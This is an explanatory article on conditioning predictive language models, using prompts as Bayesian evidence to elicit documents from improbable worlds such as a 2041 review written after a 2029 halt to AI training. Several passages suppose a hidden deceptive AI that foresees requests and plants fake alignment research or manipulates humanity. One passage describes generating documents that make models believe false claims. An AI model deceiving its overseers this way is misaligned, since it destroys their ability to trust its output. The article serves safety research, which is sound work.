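# Making improbable conditions believable to a text predictor

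## How a text predictor reads a prompt as evidence

A large language model is a program that estimates which text will follow a given text. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using these models to produce documents from situations that never existed, such as a research report from a world where work on AI stopped decades ago. The user writes the opening of the document, called the prompt, and the model writes the rest. But strange openings mostly occur in novels, hoaxes and test questions, so a good predictor may continue the prompt as one of those. The techniques for preventing this all rely on the model treating the prompt as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing.

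### Prediction as inference about a source

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of existing writing, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

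Text prediction does not explicitly involve authors, genres or dates, but they matter because they help predict what comes next. The words "the defendant" are likely to be followed by different text in a court judgment than in a thriller. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the language model GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On its own, "Marie Curie was" could just as well be followed by "a physicist", but the two earlier lines are evidence that this document lists nationalities.

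*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from the document to the world that produced it. It compares a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. In this comparison, a prompt is an observation through the camera. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced that observation, and predicts what else the camera would show in those states.

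A predictor can also infer past conditions from later events. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. What the predictor infers also depends on the information it already has. If a prompt says that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. The prompt's author chooses the observation but doesn't directly control the explanation.

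Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a version of GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what a present-day article with that title would say. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The added words changed the kind of document the model wrote but did not make the solution real, and the experimenters could not tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at one.

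### Base models and chat models

Training a model only to predict text produces a base model. Developers usually train it further, often on human ratings of its answers, to produce a chat model, which responds to a user. A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, because documents that list questions are common.

The techniques began with base models because a prompt to a base model has a fairly definite meaning. It represents a piece of text that appeared in the world the training data came from. Training on ratings makes that meaning less definite, because the output then also depends on what the raters preferred. A chat model also receives its prompt as a message from a user, so a peculiar document always has an ordinary explanation, which is that somebody typed it in. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that many chat models still work as predictors,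 but were unsure. Their demonstration used a model with this further training. When they had the base version always choose the most likely token, it tended to repeat itself or recite memorised passages.

### The odds formula

Let W be the intended world, the situation that the prompt's author wants the model to assume. Let R be a rival explanation of why the text exists, such as fiction, and let x be the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

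P(W|x)/P(R|x) = P(W)/P(R) × P(x|W)/P(x|R)

Suppose a mother gets a message from an unknown number: "Hi Mum, dropped my phone in the sink, this is my new number." Either her son wrote it (W) or a fraudster did (R).

The first term on the right, P(W)/P(R), is the prior odds, or the relative probability of the two explanations before she considers the wording. If fraudsters send nine messages like this for every one from a real child, the prior odds are one to nine.

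The second term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of this exact wording if the son wrote it, divided by its probability if a fraudster did. The sink hardly affects this ratio, because fraudsters copy what children write. But suppose the message also asks about the dog by name, which one in ten real messages does and only one in a thousand fraudulent ones. The likelihood ratio is then 100. Multiplying the two terms on the right gives the posterior odds on the left, which are about eleven to one that the son wrote the message.

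Prompt writers can learn more from the sink. A detail, however vivid, helps only if the rival explanation would have produced it less often than the improbable world would, and a competent novelist can produce nearly any detail. An improbable world also starts with a very small P(W), which the text has to make up for. If there are several rival explanations, the formula applies to each in turn.

### What the proposal was for

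The proposal took shape in two posts that Adam Jermyn published in 2022. The first, *Conditioning Generative Models*, assumes an ideal model that predicts real-world text well whatever the prompt contains. Jermyn's opening example introduces "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" and has a human interview her. This text fits a capable and honest researcher, but it also fits an overconfident one or a hostile AI that is playing along. Adding that Alice has proved 132 theorems makes the overconfident researcher less likely, since such a person could rarely have done it, but does little to rule out the hostile AI, which could prove them too.

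To expose a hostile AI, Jermyn tried describing worlds in which it would gain by showing itself. In the first draft, all of humanity had promised to hand control to any superhuman AI, which an AI in that story might well find suspicious. To make the condition more believable, Jermyn replaced humanity with the leaders of a single country, perhaps one losing a war. He then cut the condition down to a statement that such opportunities exist, leaving the model to fill in the most likely details.

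Jermyn's other idea, "Patient Research", requires a much stranger world. In the year 2000, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and begins spending 2% of its income on alignment. It keeps this up for two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers produce a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, with proofs, and others spend a century checking it. The prompt ends where the textbook's contents begin. Jermyn conceded that the argument relies heavily on the model's robustness to such conditions.

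Hubinger and colleagues wanted a model to produce research that humans could have written, since they judged text by human authors fairly safe, but that was better than what humans have written so far. A prompt that fits the ordinary present gets ordinary present-day research, however capable the model is. A prompt set in the future might get something better, but the model may predict text written by an AI, possibly one with aims of its own. Good work is itself evidence of an AI author, just as an exceptionally strong game of chess suggested exceptional human players in 1990 but a computer in 2022. So they looked for conditions under which humans do difficult work with no advanced AI around, all of which are improbable because they differ from the world the training data describe.

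The departure has its own danger, because a good predictor will favour the least improbable explanation for what it reads. Human researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment completely within a year. It is also unlikely that a deceptive AI already exists and has published a fake solution, but if this is the likelier explanation, the user gets a prediction of what a deceptive AI would write. Readers raised the same worry under Jermyn's first post, and one argued that worlds with little probability given today's facts would mostly turn out to be dangerous. A reply asked why an AI takeover should be likelier than humans simply having done something odd. The thread did not settle this disagreement about prior odds. Another reader doubted that a model would simulate a civilisation at all, when it could predict the text of the book directly.

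Jermyn's second post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, no longer assumes an ideal model. A real model might fail to work out the consequences of a changed past. If the prompt says the industrial revolution never happened, the model might still mention aeroplanes because its training text is full of them. Jermyn therefore allowed only conditions on the future, and preferred mild ones. A user might ask for the next five years of an alignment research forum, or suppose that the United States bans the export of designs for machine learning chips. Such a ban would fit the country's record of protectionism and delay advanced AI by a few years. Larger changes would come later and in small steps.

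### Whether models weigh evidence this way

All of this assumes that a model's predictions shift roughly according to the odds formula. Xie and colleagues were the first to examine this assumption carefully, as an explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their setting, each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs which tokens tend to follow which, so a model that predicts such documents perfectly must estimate the concept from the text so far. They proved that the model's best guess becomes the correct one as the number of examples in a prompt grows, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy.

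They then trained small models on about ten million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples but collapsed when the prompt used a concept absent from training, as the formula predicts, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. An intended world assembled from familiar parts may escape this limit, but the experiment does not show that it does. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

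*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test on real base models. It uses pairs of statements, such as "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" and "My favourite author is Jane Austen", and a piece of evidence, such as "I prefer reading social observers". It computes the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds separately from each model's token probabilities, then checks whether the three agree with Bayes' theorem. Over 6,460 cases, the correlation between the shift in odds that the theorem requires and the shift that occurred rose steadily with model size, from about 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

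However, on a logarithmic scale, the models in Imran and colleagues' main comparison moved only 30% to 48% as far as they should have. If those figures hold, a detail that should multiply the odds by 100, like the dog's name, would multiply them by only about four to nine, and the mother would be left undecided at best. Imran and colleagues suspect the models fell short partly because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names being compared. They tested no models above 15 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

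Chat models show a similar pattern. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers in the style of an unusual persona, such as a psychopath, and measured how often the model then answered in character. Taking logarithms turns the odds formula into a sum. Their version adds a starting value, for the persona's prior odds, to a term that grows with the number of examples, but less than proportionally. With a further term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, the formula predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98. They fitted the starting value and the growth rate to the data, so the result supports the shape of the formula more than its numbers. In practice, this shape means that added examples change the behaviour little for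 a long stretch, and then a few more flip it.

Position in the prompt also matters. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) found in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* that models steadily discount older evidence. This made some sense because the dice changed during their tests, but it would be a problem in a long document that establishes its world on the first page.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents the best-known evidence against the Bayesian reading. Its test applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as patients' results in a drug trial. The model generates results for the next few patients, and predicts again with those results added to the prompt. The generated results carry no new information, so a Bayesian model's prediction, averaged over many repetitions, should stay the same. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5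 and GPT-4 all violated this requirement in some settings, and the drift appeared as the generated sequence grew longer. A model writing a long continuation also predicts from its own output, so the conditions established by the prompt may not hold ten pages later.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result and measure how much the violations worsen predictions. They had two Qwen models predict the next symbol in random strings of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the predictions were worse than the exact Bayesian ones by 0.020 and 0.011 bits, where losing one bit means halving the probability given to the right answer. This very small loss could be measured because coin flips have a known correct answer, which a world that banned machine learning in 2000 does not. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent*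 (2026) makes the general point that it is often unclear which Bayesian answer models trained on ordinary text should match.

Newer models have narrowed the gap, but they rely on step-by-step reasoning to do so. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on Twenty Questions and on identifying fictional proteins from laboratory results. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model strayed far from Bayes' rule and was much worse than an ideal reasoner at finding the answer. With it, most of the gap closed, and the probabilities were nearly exact in the simpler protein task. A base model continuing a document doesn't reason this way before its next token, so the results without reasoning are the better guide here. Those results are still indirect evidence, because the tests asked for probabilities over hypotheses, whereas a prompt about an unusual world relies on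 a weighting that nobody asks the model to report.

The formula can still be useful under these conditions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates it, and that the system's deviations from it are informative too. For a prompt's author, the formula is a fair guide to which of two drafts favours the intended world, but the author would need to test a particular model to measure how far either draft moves it.

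## Choosing the condition and listing the explanations that compete with it

Suppose someone wants to read a review article that human researchers published in 2041, in a world where large AI training runs stopped in 2029. (A review article surveys a field's findings so far, and a training run is the long computation that produces a new model.) The prompt will be the article's opening page. Before drafting it, the prompt writer must choose the condition, meaning what the model should take as given, and work out what else could explain such a page.

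### From the wanted world to a condition

It helps to start with the article's purpose. Here the user wants research that people did over twelve years without powerful AI doing it for them. That requires a world where researchers kept their jobs, their journals and some computers, and where no AI became capable enough to write the article itself. It doesn't require a world government, or two thousand years of patience as in Jermyn's "Patient Research". It is enough that "large training runs stopped", which is a weaker condition than "AI research stopped".

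The next step is to ask what could have stopped the runs. Hubinger and colleagues list several events that would slow AI down: a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, an international dispute that damages supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, an AI winter (a long slump in funding and interest), and a catastrophic solar flare. They even consider an all-out nuclear war in which enough AI safety researchers survive to carry on working. The event only has to slow AI a great deal without being too unlikely, so it need not be desirable.

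The cause matters to someone who wants a review article. A nuclear war might leave no journals to publish it, and an AI winter might leave nobody with the funding to write it. An agreement between governments would stop the runs but keep the universities open. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* describes a stranger cause, a religion that finds dignity only in the fruits of human work and steers civilisation towards exploring space. Jermyn thought this unlikely but not implausible. He also warned that when a prompt combines several large, related shifts in human values, the most likely explanation becomes a hidden AI manipulating humanity.

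"Unlikely" here means unlikely by the model's estimate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model might come to understand international politics better than its users and assign a much lower probability to nuclear war than they do. An author who picks the cause that seems least surprising to them may therefore pick one that is very unlikely by the model's estimate.

### Observing a halt and causing one

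People who say "suppose large training runs had stopped in 2029" often mean roughly that we should keep the world as it was until 2029, stop the runs from outside, and see what follows. Researchers who study causation call this an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas, which feeds the flame, which cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. An intervention on the flame sets it low by some outside means, such as burning kerosene in the grill, whatever the position of the knob. The meat then comes out rare, even though the knob is still on high. Someone who merely sees a low flame, however, will conclude that the knob is probably turned down.

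A predictor treats the prompt as an observation, so its output depends on what most likely caused the thing observed. If the most likely cause of a halt is a disaster, the article will come from a world recovering from a disaster, even though the prompt never mentioned one. The dispute under *Conditioning Generative Models* was about such a hidden cause. Jermyn inferred from a ban on simulations that there was a powerful religion that distrusts computers, while another reader inferred a secret AI takeover.

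A small model from von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, illustrates the size of the effect. Its three unlabelled quantities can stand here for the severity of a catastrophe (X), the strictness of a halt to AI training (Y) and the damage to research institutions (Z). X varies at random around zero, Y equals X plus a random influence of its own, and Z equals X plus Y plus another random influence. Setting Y to 3 from outside leaves the expected severity at 0 and makes the expected damage 3. Observing that Y is 3 raises the expected severity to 1.5 and the expected damage to 4.5, because on average half of an unusually strict halt is due to the catastrophe.

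Von Kügelgen and colleagues mainly study cases where the actual values are already known, say X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and someone asks what Z would have been had Y been 3. An intervention gives one answer, Z = 3. "Backtracking" instead keeps the causal laws fixed and revises the earlier circumstances, so Z would be 3 if the whole change came from Y's own random influence, 4 if it came from X, and 3.5 if the two shared it equally. A condition can therefore leave its cause open, and an author who cares about the cause has to supply evidence about that too. The paper also cites psychological experiments in which people switched between the two readings depending on context, so an author can easily write a prompt with an intervention in mind and forget that the model will backtrack.

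Sequence models make mistakes when they treat their own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model is built of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, then predicts the prize with certainty because it treats the choice as the informed expert's. The correct probability is one half. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what came before them.

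Conditioning on an invented document depends on the inference that Ortega and colleagues want to remove. The prompt's author wrote the opening page, which claims to come from 2041, and could have written it without any halt taking place. A model that treated the page as an intervention would therefore not change its predictions about 2029. The technique works only if the model treats the page as the product of the process it appears to come from, so that explanation has to compete with the true one, that the prompt's author invented the page.

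The prompt also can't make the halt a fact, because it only supplies an observation. News reports of a worldwide halt are consistent with a real halt, but also with one that several governments are secretly evading. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, james.lucassen and evhub (2022) asked whether developers could train a model to accept statements from an "omniscient narrator", which would let a user stipulate, for example, what a world leader privately thinks. They left the question open.

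### What an improbable condition costs

The same post has the clearest account of how an improbable condition strengthens a rival explanation. (Evhub is Evan Hubinger, who mentored Lucassen, the post's writer.) Its example is a prompt made of invented press statements, news articles and research papers, ending with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030". The worrying rival explanation is that a hidden AI has arranged events so that anyone who asks a model for this world receives text the AI wrote. The post assumes that such an AI could foresee the conditions people would ask for and bring them about almost every time. Without the AI, the condition comes about with some probability x, so observing it multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by about 1/x.

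If n is the probability the model gives to a world without a hidden AI before it reads the prompt, the probability afterwards is:

nx / (nx + 1 − n)

With n at 99%, a one-in-ten condition leaves about 91%, and a one-in-a-hundred condition leaves about 50%. A halt set in 2029 doesn't raise n, because it can't rule out an AI that was already hiding before then.

james.lucassen and evhub derive a lower limit from this. Nobody should use a condition whose probability is below the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding in some other way. If those odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, the limit is about one in 400, and below it the other plan is the better bet. They expected sensible plans to stay well above the limit, since going near it would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

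They advise thinking about specific mechanisms when estimating how probable a condition is, but leaving them out of the condition itself, which should be "the broadest possible sufficient condition". They add that the condition only has to lead to a written document, because text is all the user can take away. Somebody in 2041 must have written the review article, even if nobody acted on it.

In the comments under the post, Jermyn questioned the assumption that a hidden AI could foresee the request. If the user picks one of ten conditions at random, the AI can guess the right one only a tenth of the time. Lucassen replied with an example in which the user picks at random from four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a natural probability of one in eight. A hidden AI guesses the chosen condition with probability one in four, so the odds of a hidden AI double. But asking for "any one of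 the four" gives a condition with probability one half, which also doubles the odds, so randomising gains nothing over making this less demanding request. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea.

The advice still requires judgement, because the broadest condition may not be sufficient. Suppose that agreements between governments account for half the probability of a halt in 2029, and disasters for the other half. An author who leaves the cause open gets an article written after a disaster half the time. Mentioning an agreement rules out the disasters and halves the condition's probability, which adds only one bit of surprise. Adding the city where the governments signed and the number of signatories rules out nothing harmful. If the competing explanation is an AI that foresees every request, each of these details makes the condition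 less probable by comparison. If it is fiction, the details mostly cancel out, since a novelist is about as unlikely as a real conference to choose that city and that number.

The improbability of the halt itself doesn't cancel out when we compare explanations. The argument about hidden AI also applies to every explanation under which the page could exist without a halt. A novelist can write about a treaty that doesn't exist, so the treaty's improbability counts only against the reading that the page is genuine.

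To decide how improbable a condition to use, Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring how the model's output improves down the list, and stopping where it no longer does. Going further adds risk without improving the output.

### The rival explanations

The list for the 2041 article should include at least seven other explanations of the page. Certain features make each one more likely, and each would lead the model to write something different.

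| Explanation | Features that favour it | What the model would write next |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Dramatic events; explanations of things every reader in 2041 would know | Scenes, characters, a twist |
| Forecast | A future date combined with the worries of the present | Predictions argued from today's facts |
| Satire | A grand title, joke names, publication on 1 April | Exaggeration and a punchline |
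| Hoax | Sensational claims and too much insistence that they are true | More claims, or somebody debunking them |
| Error | One odd date on an otherwise ordinary page | An ordinary article from the present |
| AI-written text | Smooth, generic prose, or work better than people are known to produce | Whatever the model expects an AI to write |
| A researcher's prompt | Background that no real reader needs; a page that breaks off just before the useful part | A longer prompt, or the next entry in a collection of prompts |

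A future date alone may lead a model to judge a text inauthentic. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

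Google's Gemini 3, a later chat model, rejected true documents for much the same reason. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, and it had no internet connection when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first tried it in 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year*, Karpathy gave it news articles and images from 2025, and it dismissed them as fabricated, possibly as part of a trick or an elaborate joke. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the model was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, the summary of its reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario". Its training as a chat model may have made it more likely than a base model to reject such documents. Still, these documents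 were real and dated only slightly beyond the training data. Karpathy's dispute ended once the model could look things up, but a search can't confirm an article dated 2041.

AI authorship can become the more likely explanation for a text while the model is writing it. In another test by Hubinger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article under the heading "The future of AI" and ended by stating that an AI had written it. When the experimenters put the words "This article was written by" directly under the heading, the model continued with the name Sophia. It may have recognised its own style by the end of the article, or it may have learned that only AI articles name their author at the end. Further training may also have made this model more likely to describe itself as an AI. If style was the cause, a prompt that is convincing at first could stop being convincing over a long continuation.

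Hubinger and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully disguise a prompt as a real page. A real page from the future might contain things that are much easier to check than to make up, such as the factors of a very large number. The prompt's author can leave such material out and let the model fill the gap, but a gap exactly where forgery is difficult is itself a clue that the page is fake. james.lucassen and evhub likewise wondered whether a superhuman model would find invented documents obviously fake, however much work went into them. A more hopeful possibility is that a model recognises the prompt and still predicts what would follow if the page were real. Hubinger and colleagues found this plausible but couldn't say whether training would produce such a model.

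People also write convincing imitations without any AI in mind. For *CHI 2039* (2014), Baumer, Ahn and colleagues invited abstracts for papers that might appear 25 years later at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They received 33 and published 15. Some are obviously fictional, including one with an extraterrestrial liaison officer as co-author. But Andreas Riener's "Twenty Years of Autonomous Driving: A Review" is very close to the running example. It looks back from 2039 to a first self-driving car in 2019 and compares statistics from American, European and Chinese agencies for 2016 and 2036, with all the 2036 figures invented. It reports that private car ownership fell by 17% in the United States and 29% in Europe but rose by 3% in China.

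*Pushing the limits of design fiction* (Lindley and Coulton, 2016) discusses *Game of Drones*, an imitation research paper whose content is entirely fictional, which is revealed only in the concluding paragraph. A predictor that had read everything before that paragraph could not have told from the format that the research never happened.

### The running example in numbers

All the numbers in this calculation are made up for illustration. It sorts the explanations into three groups. "Genuine" means that human researchers published the article in 2041, after training runs stopped in 2029. "Fiction" covers stories and openly speculative writing, including forecasts and satire. "Deliberate imitation" covers hoaxes, fictional papers and researchers' prompts, all written to look like a genuine article. For brevity, the calculation leaves out errors and AI-written text.

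Suppose the genuine reading has a weight of 1, fiction 1,000 and deliberate imitation 20 before the model processes any format or metadata. The genuine reading then has a probability of 1 in 1,021, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the author now formats the page as a review article, and this format is 100 times more likely in genuine text than in fiction. By the odds formula, fiction's weight falls from 1,000 to 10. The author then adds metadata, such as a date and a publisher, which is five times more likely on a genuine article than on fiction that already has the right format. This reduces fiction's weight to 2.

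| Evidence on the page | Genuine | Fiction | Imitation | Probability of genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition alone | 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 1/1,021, about 0.1% |
| With the format | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1/31, about 3.2% |
| With the format and metadata | 1 | 2 | 20 | 1/23, about 4.3% |
| With fiction ruled out entirely | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1/21, about 4.8% |

The imitation column never changes, because an imitator copies the format and the metadata too. The two cues together made the genuine reading more than forty times as probable, but the odds are still 22 to 1 against it. Adding more cues of this kind can't raise its probability above 1 in 21.

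This limit matters even when an imitation is convincing. In 2014, Riener wrote a plausible review of twenty years of driverless cars, but it could contain only what someone knew or could guess at the time. A model that treats the 2041 page as an imitation will predict a similar article, with invented findings where real ones would go.

To raise the limit, the author needs either a cue that imitators usually get wrong or a less surprising condition. Suppose a condition ten times as probable still serves the purpose, and the other two weights stay the same. The genuine reading then starts at 10 in 1,030, or about 1%. The same format and metadata raise it to 10 in 32, or about 31%, and the limit rises to 10 in 30, or about 33%. The gain will be smaller if novelists and imitators also write more often about the milder world, which they may well do, since forecasts are often about near and ordinary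 futures.

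## Writing the condition into a realistic document

In that calculation, laying the page out as a review article made fiction a hundred times less likely relative to a genuine article. The page needs more than headings to have that effect. It has to look like something people in the intended world wrote for their own reasons, and mention the halt the way they would.

### Ruling out unwanted continuations

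The approach comes from early work with GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, pointed out that the model's probabilities cover all the ways anybody might continue a prompt, rather than how one particular person would. The prompt's author therefore needs words that fit only the wanted continuation.

Their main example was translation from French. With OpenAI's own prompt, GPT-3 sometimes wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks. Both are reasonable guesses, because such a page could come from a longer French passage or a student's worksheet. Reynolds and McDonell instead tried two labelled lines, "French:" followed by the sentence and "English:" followed by nothing. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, the larger of two GPT-3 versions scored 18.7 with OpenAI's prompt and 33.3 with the labels. A prompt that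 introduced a masterful, flawless translator scored 32.9, so praising the translator didn't help the larger version, though it raised the smaller version's score by three points. Adding a worked example to the labelled lines lowered the larger version's score to 27.6, because the model sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

Others who experimented with GPT-3 called it a simulator. On this view, the model is a general rule for continuing whatever situation the text sets up, much as the laws of physics apply to any arrangement of objects. The authors and characters are part of that situation, so a different prompt produces different ones, with different knowledge and aims.

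*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows on a small scale how a model can infer what kind of author wrote a text. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 artificial documents, each a list of ten statements with no author identified. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity partway through a document identified the kind of author correctly 98% of the time.

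Andreas also discusses an experiment in which Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked full-sized models questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts contained any information about the test questions, and they changed only what sort of person seemed to be answering.

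This is encouraging for someone who wants an article from 2041. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins to argue that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it well, a model has to predict what else such an author believes, however rare the belief is. Similarly, a page by someone who has lived with the halt for twelve years should lead the model to predict what else that person would know.

### Drafting the page

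The document should be of a type that exists in the intended world, contains the text the user wants, and gives its author a reason to mention the condition. A 2041 review of coral reef research fails the third requirement, because its author would have no reason to mention the halt in AI training. A news report about the halt would mention it repeatedly but contain no research. A review of research on how language models store facts meets all three requirements, because the halt determines which models researchers can study.

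The safest way to get the structure and register right is to start from a real review in the same field. The prompt's author can copy its headings, sentence length and degree of caution, and change only what twelve years without large training runs would have changed.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) generated documents that treat false claims as true, in order to train a model on them. For each claim, one model suggested eighteen types of document, and another wrote them in six registers, from encyclopedic to casual. Each document took one of four stances, stating the claim outright, assuming it as background, mentioning it in passing or elaborating on it. A final edit removed placeholders, hedging, comments about the text itself and any allusion to the truth. A prompt's author can use this procedure as a checklist, choosing a stance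 and making the same cuts.

The prompt should end where the wanted text is the most natural thing to come next. If it ends after the first paragraph of the introduction, the model will write more introduction. Abstracts usually report findings, so including one would force the prompt's author to invent some, and the model would then write an article that supports them. The prompt should instead leave out the abstract and end under the heading where the findings begin. Researchers' prompts tend to stop just before the useful part, so it may help to write the first sentence or two of the findings section, on a well-established point. This also shows the model how much detail to give.

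For the running example, the page might read:

> **How language models store facts: a review of studies from 2030 to 2040**
>
> **1. Introduction**
>
> Most of the studies we review examine one of eleven large models that predate the 2029 treaty. Results from different laboratories are therefore easier to compare than they were in the 2020s, but we cannot say whether they would hold in a larger model. Section 5 covers the smaller models that laboratories may still train.
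>
> **2. Where the evidence agrees**

The halt appears here among the limitations of the evidence, where a reviewer would mention it. The phrase "the 2029 treaty" gives the cause, and the authors don't explain the treaty because their readers already know about it.

### Announcing the halt or taking it for granted

There are two more obvious ways to write this prompt. One is a bare instruction:

> Write a review article from 2041, in a world where large AI training runs stopped in 2029.

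To a base model, a request to write an article looks like an assignment rather than the start of the article, so the model might continue with a word limit, a second assignment or a student's attempt. A chat model will probably comply, but the request makes clear that the article is an exercise.

The other way is to announce the premise above the article:

> In 2029, the world's governments signed a treaty that stopped all large AI training runs. In 2041, human researchers still did all scientific work, including writing the review article below.

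This gives the model more information than the draft review does, and more clearly. But people rarely explain what all their readers already know. A researcher in 2041 has no more reason to say that humans do the science than a researcher in 1990 had. A novelist does, because the novel's readers live in a world without the treaty, and so does someone writing a test question or a prompt.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 200 genuine articles explains the treaty in its opening lines, and that half of fictional ones do. Including the explanation would then multiply the odds that the article is fictional by 100, which would cancel the whole gain from the format.

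A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) defines presuppositions as information that speakers expect to be common ground. The question "Did Thomas find out that Anna skipped school?" presupposes that Anna skipped school. Listeners often accept a presupposition without comment and adjust their beliefs, which linguists call accommodation.

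Language models can do something similar with claims that people would reject. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) deliberately used blatantly false claims. In one test, a Llama model was asked whether the AfD, a right-wing German party, resented the fact that one of its politicians had held a language course at a rival party's conference. The model replied that the party had taken it badly. This shows that a model may go along with an implied claim, but not that it would go on to predict a world in which the claim is true.

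Stating a premise openly sometimes works. Encyclopedias, textbooks and histories routinely explain things that many of their readers already know, and the Professor Smith prompt worked although it introduced the professor openly. An implied condition can also be too faint. If the draft review said only that most studies use older models, the model might continue the text as if the reason were a shortage of money. When no natural hint is clear enough, the prompt's author can switch to a document type that would explain the halt anyway, such as a textbook chapter, but the continuation will then be a textbook chapter too.

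### What experiments on format measure

Most experiments on prompt format measure accuracy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a study in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters that left the meaning unchanged shifted some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a comparison of plain text with three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best in every case, and more capable models were less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

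Such figures may have little to do with how a model interprets a document. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers 140,000 answers from four chat models to questions from seven tasks, presented in five wrappers. The differences in accuracy depended largely on whether the scoring program could read the answers. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested four models on questions using documents presented in fourteen ways, including summaries and rewrites. Neither wording nor structure determined whether a model could use a document that contained the answer. So a model can probably extract the claim that a treaty exists from almost any page, but that doesn't show whether it will treat the page as genuine.

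In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how layout affects a model's internal activity by having another model rewrite people's ordinary chatbot requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A classifier trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate test items from ordinary requests labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the originals. Rewriting the requests in formal academic prose, without changing the layout, had almost no effect.

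This suggests that answer options and rigid templates are riskier in a prompt than a stiff tone. But the result comes from one small model, and in the classifier's training examples, layout and purpose always went together. When Devbunova retrained it on examples that separated the two, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. So the original classifier had learned to detect the layout of a test, and its results don't show that the model itself interpreted the requests as tests.

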